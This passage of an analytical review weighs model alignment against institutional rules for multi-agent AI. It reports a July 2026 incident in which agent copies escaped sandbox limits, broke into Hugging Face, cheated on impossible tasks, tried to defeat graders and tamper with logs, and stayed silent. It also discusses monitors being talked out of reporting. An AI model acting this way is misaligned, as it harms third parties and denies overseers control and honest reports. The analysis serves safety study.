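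The claim that the agents' goals don't matter is also too strong. A penalty has to take away something the agent values, and the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured did not reliably work as incentives. Blocking an action or suspending an account doesn't depend on what the agent values, so the proposal's restrictions are better justified than its fines.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) also uses the language of institutions, but applies it to the inside of a single AI system, where modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation compete for computing resources. If the system makes up a fact, the knowledge module detects the conflict with its records, and the modules responsible get fewer resources next time. Chai presents this as a complement to training on human feedback and doesn't test it as a method of alignment. The design depends on the knowledge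 module detecting made-up facts, which is much of the original problem. In a budget, work on this design belongs under improving the model.

#### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg asks for less than Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do, and covers more. Drawing on research about shared resources, science and organisations, Törnberg proposes seven principles and illustrates them with a journal for AI researchers:

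| Principle | In the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews, or operators trading favours |
| Authority is accountable | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors entrench themselves |
| Different jobs stay separate | Reviewers judge soundness apart from importance | The separate parts stop working together |
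| Judgments are independent | Reviewers use different models and write before seeing other reviews | Different models share the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn credit, and papers stay open to revision | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose the goals and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
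| Rules adapt | Organisers compare rules and revise them | Agents develop habits that get around the new rules |

The fourth and sixth principles differ most from advice for a human journal. Copies of one model can agree without adding any evidence, and a group of agents can become very good at something nobody asked for. Törnberg therefore wants experiments to score what a group can accomplish separately from whether it stays within its authorised purpose.

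Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses. MoltJournal puts five of them into practice, but even if the journal works, only the matched comparison Törnberg proposes could show that its rules are better than others.

### Who enforces the rules

If an AI agent runs the institution, the model matters again. Suppose the server's owner sets a penalty worth five jobs and asks an AI monitor to look for resubmissions. The monitor notices half of them. If it reports all of those, the expected penalty is 2.5 jobs, which outweighs the one job an offender gains. If it reports only 30% of them, perhaps because the offenders persuade it not to, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 jobs and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile.

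A second monitor could check the first, but it needs to be trustworthy too. The designer can end this chain of monitors with a person or a simple program. A program can count resubmissions but can't judge whether a review is thoughtful or a message misleads, so the institutions that need the most judgment also need the best models. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, a dishonest platform operator could make a sound set of rules useless. Chai makes the related point that designers' biases end up in whatever institution they design.

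Enforcers also need enough power to make penalties effective. *Mechanism design for AI*, an essay that recommends the field to people worried about conflicts between future AI systems, suggests "policing AIs" that would stop other agents from doing harm. It argues that better mechanisms would help with social dilemmas among people and among machines. But it concedes that these dilemmas would become irrelevant if a single AI quickly gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. Penalties would not constrain such an AI, so the outcome would depend only on its goals.

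Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that work on rules could also improve the models. Developers would run agents under well-designed rules and train new models to imitate the resulting behaviour. Nobody has shown that this works. The new models might learn to cooperate only while a penalty is in force, which would not help anyone who needs an honest enforcer.

### The July 2026 incident

An incident at OpenAI tested both sides of this argument outside the laboratory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring its models' cybersecurity skills in July 2026, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

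OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. The researchers had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

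Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the grader worked. No such grader existed, and submitting the answers would have earned full marks.

This evidence weakens the case for relying on deterrence. The agents expected a check and a penalty, and many responded by trying to defeat the check. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. If an agent can hide a violation and the gain outweighs the effort of hiding it, raising the penalty makes no difference.

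#### Good organisation, bad purpose

The agents had institutions and cooperative habits, but these mostly made the group better at cheating. They divided up the work, assigned owners to shared resources, and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. When impersonation became a problem, some began to sign their messages. One agent asked permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it as improper, and the first one obeyed. Agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others, a kind of contribution that designers of institutions usually struggle to get.

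The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent tried to alert a human, and only a handful where one considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would be about six in a million. Copies of one model don't make independent decisions, so a rule that relies on witnesses can fail because every copy stays silent. Some agents remarked that they had nobody to tell, so a clear way to report problems might have led some of them to speak up.

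#### Which side it supports

Törnberg opens with this incident to argue for institutional design. It shows that a group can do what its members couldn't do alone. But many of the agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, so it isn't a case of well-aligned agents producing a bad result together. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some complex cheating and taught the models to collaborate in other settings. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the training, so this part of the explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

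OpenAI's account also contains the strongest evidence for better rules. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The company's existing monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for the original tests. One of its teams had noticed some of the early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what those signs meant.

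The task set was another weak point, because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing the unsolved tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting that a task was impossible, would have taken away much of the reason to cheat.

Improving the institution around the model might still not be enough. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction in the number that misbehave could leave a few. A few can matter, because in July hundreds of agents used discoveries that a few others had made. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that tighter security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is isolating agents more strictly and monitoring them more closely, and it is also training models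 to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

### Two tests and a decision

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* recommends setting the standard for misalignment in advance. It compares calling a model misaligned because the outcome was bad to judging negligence with hindsight. So before running any tests, a company should write down what each agent is supposed to do and which actions are off limits.

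The first test runs each agent alone on its usual work. The second keeps the rules but replaces the agents with stand-ins that always do what is best for their principals within those rules. The stand-ins can be simple programs, and for a small problem like the shared server, pencil and paper are enough.

| What the tests show | What to improve |
|---|---|
| An agent fails alone, but loyal stand-ins get a good result | The model |
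| Agents do well alone, but loyal stand-ins get a bad result | The rules |
| Agents fail alone, and loyal stand-ins get a bad result | Both |
| Agents do well alone and so do the stand-ins, but the real agents fail together | Both, starting with what the agents see of each other |

An agent that invents a missing database entry belongs in the first row. A company that can't retrain its model can choose a different one. The shared server belongs in the second row, because its agents were already loyal. The last row covers behaviour that spreads. Most of Vaid's agents, for example, were honest until they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Hiding accepted cheats from other agents is a quick remedy, but training models to ignore them would last longer.

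By these tests, the July incident was mainly a failure of the model, since loyal agents would have reported the impossible tasks and stopped. But OpenAI was right to change its rules as well, because when a single disloyal agent can do irreversible damage, the rules have to hold even if the model fails. The same applies when agents enforce the rules. Anyone who uses a model as a monitor should give it the first test too, with planted violations and with other agents trying to talk it out of reporting them.

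Rules are usually quicker to change than models, so it makes sense to block a dangerous action with a rule today, even if the model is at fault. For the longer term, suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 100 and the controls miss one attempt in ten, so harm occurs in one task out of 1,000. Halving either rate would reduce this to one in 2,000, so the money should go to whichever is cheaper to halve.

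That calculation treats the misses as random, but the agents in July looked for the gaps and shared the ones they found. When a model does this, well over one in ten attempts can get through, so money spent on reducing the attempts is worth more than the calculation suggests.
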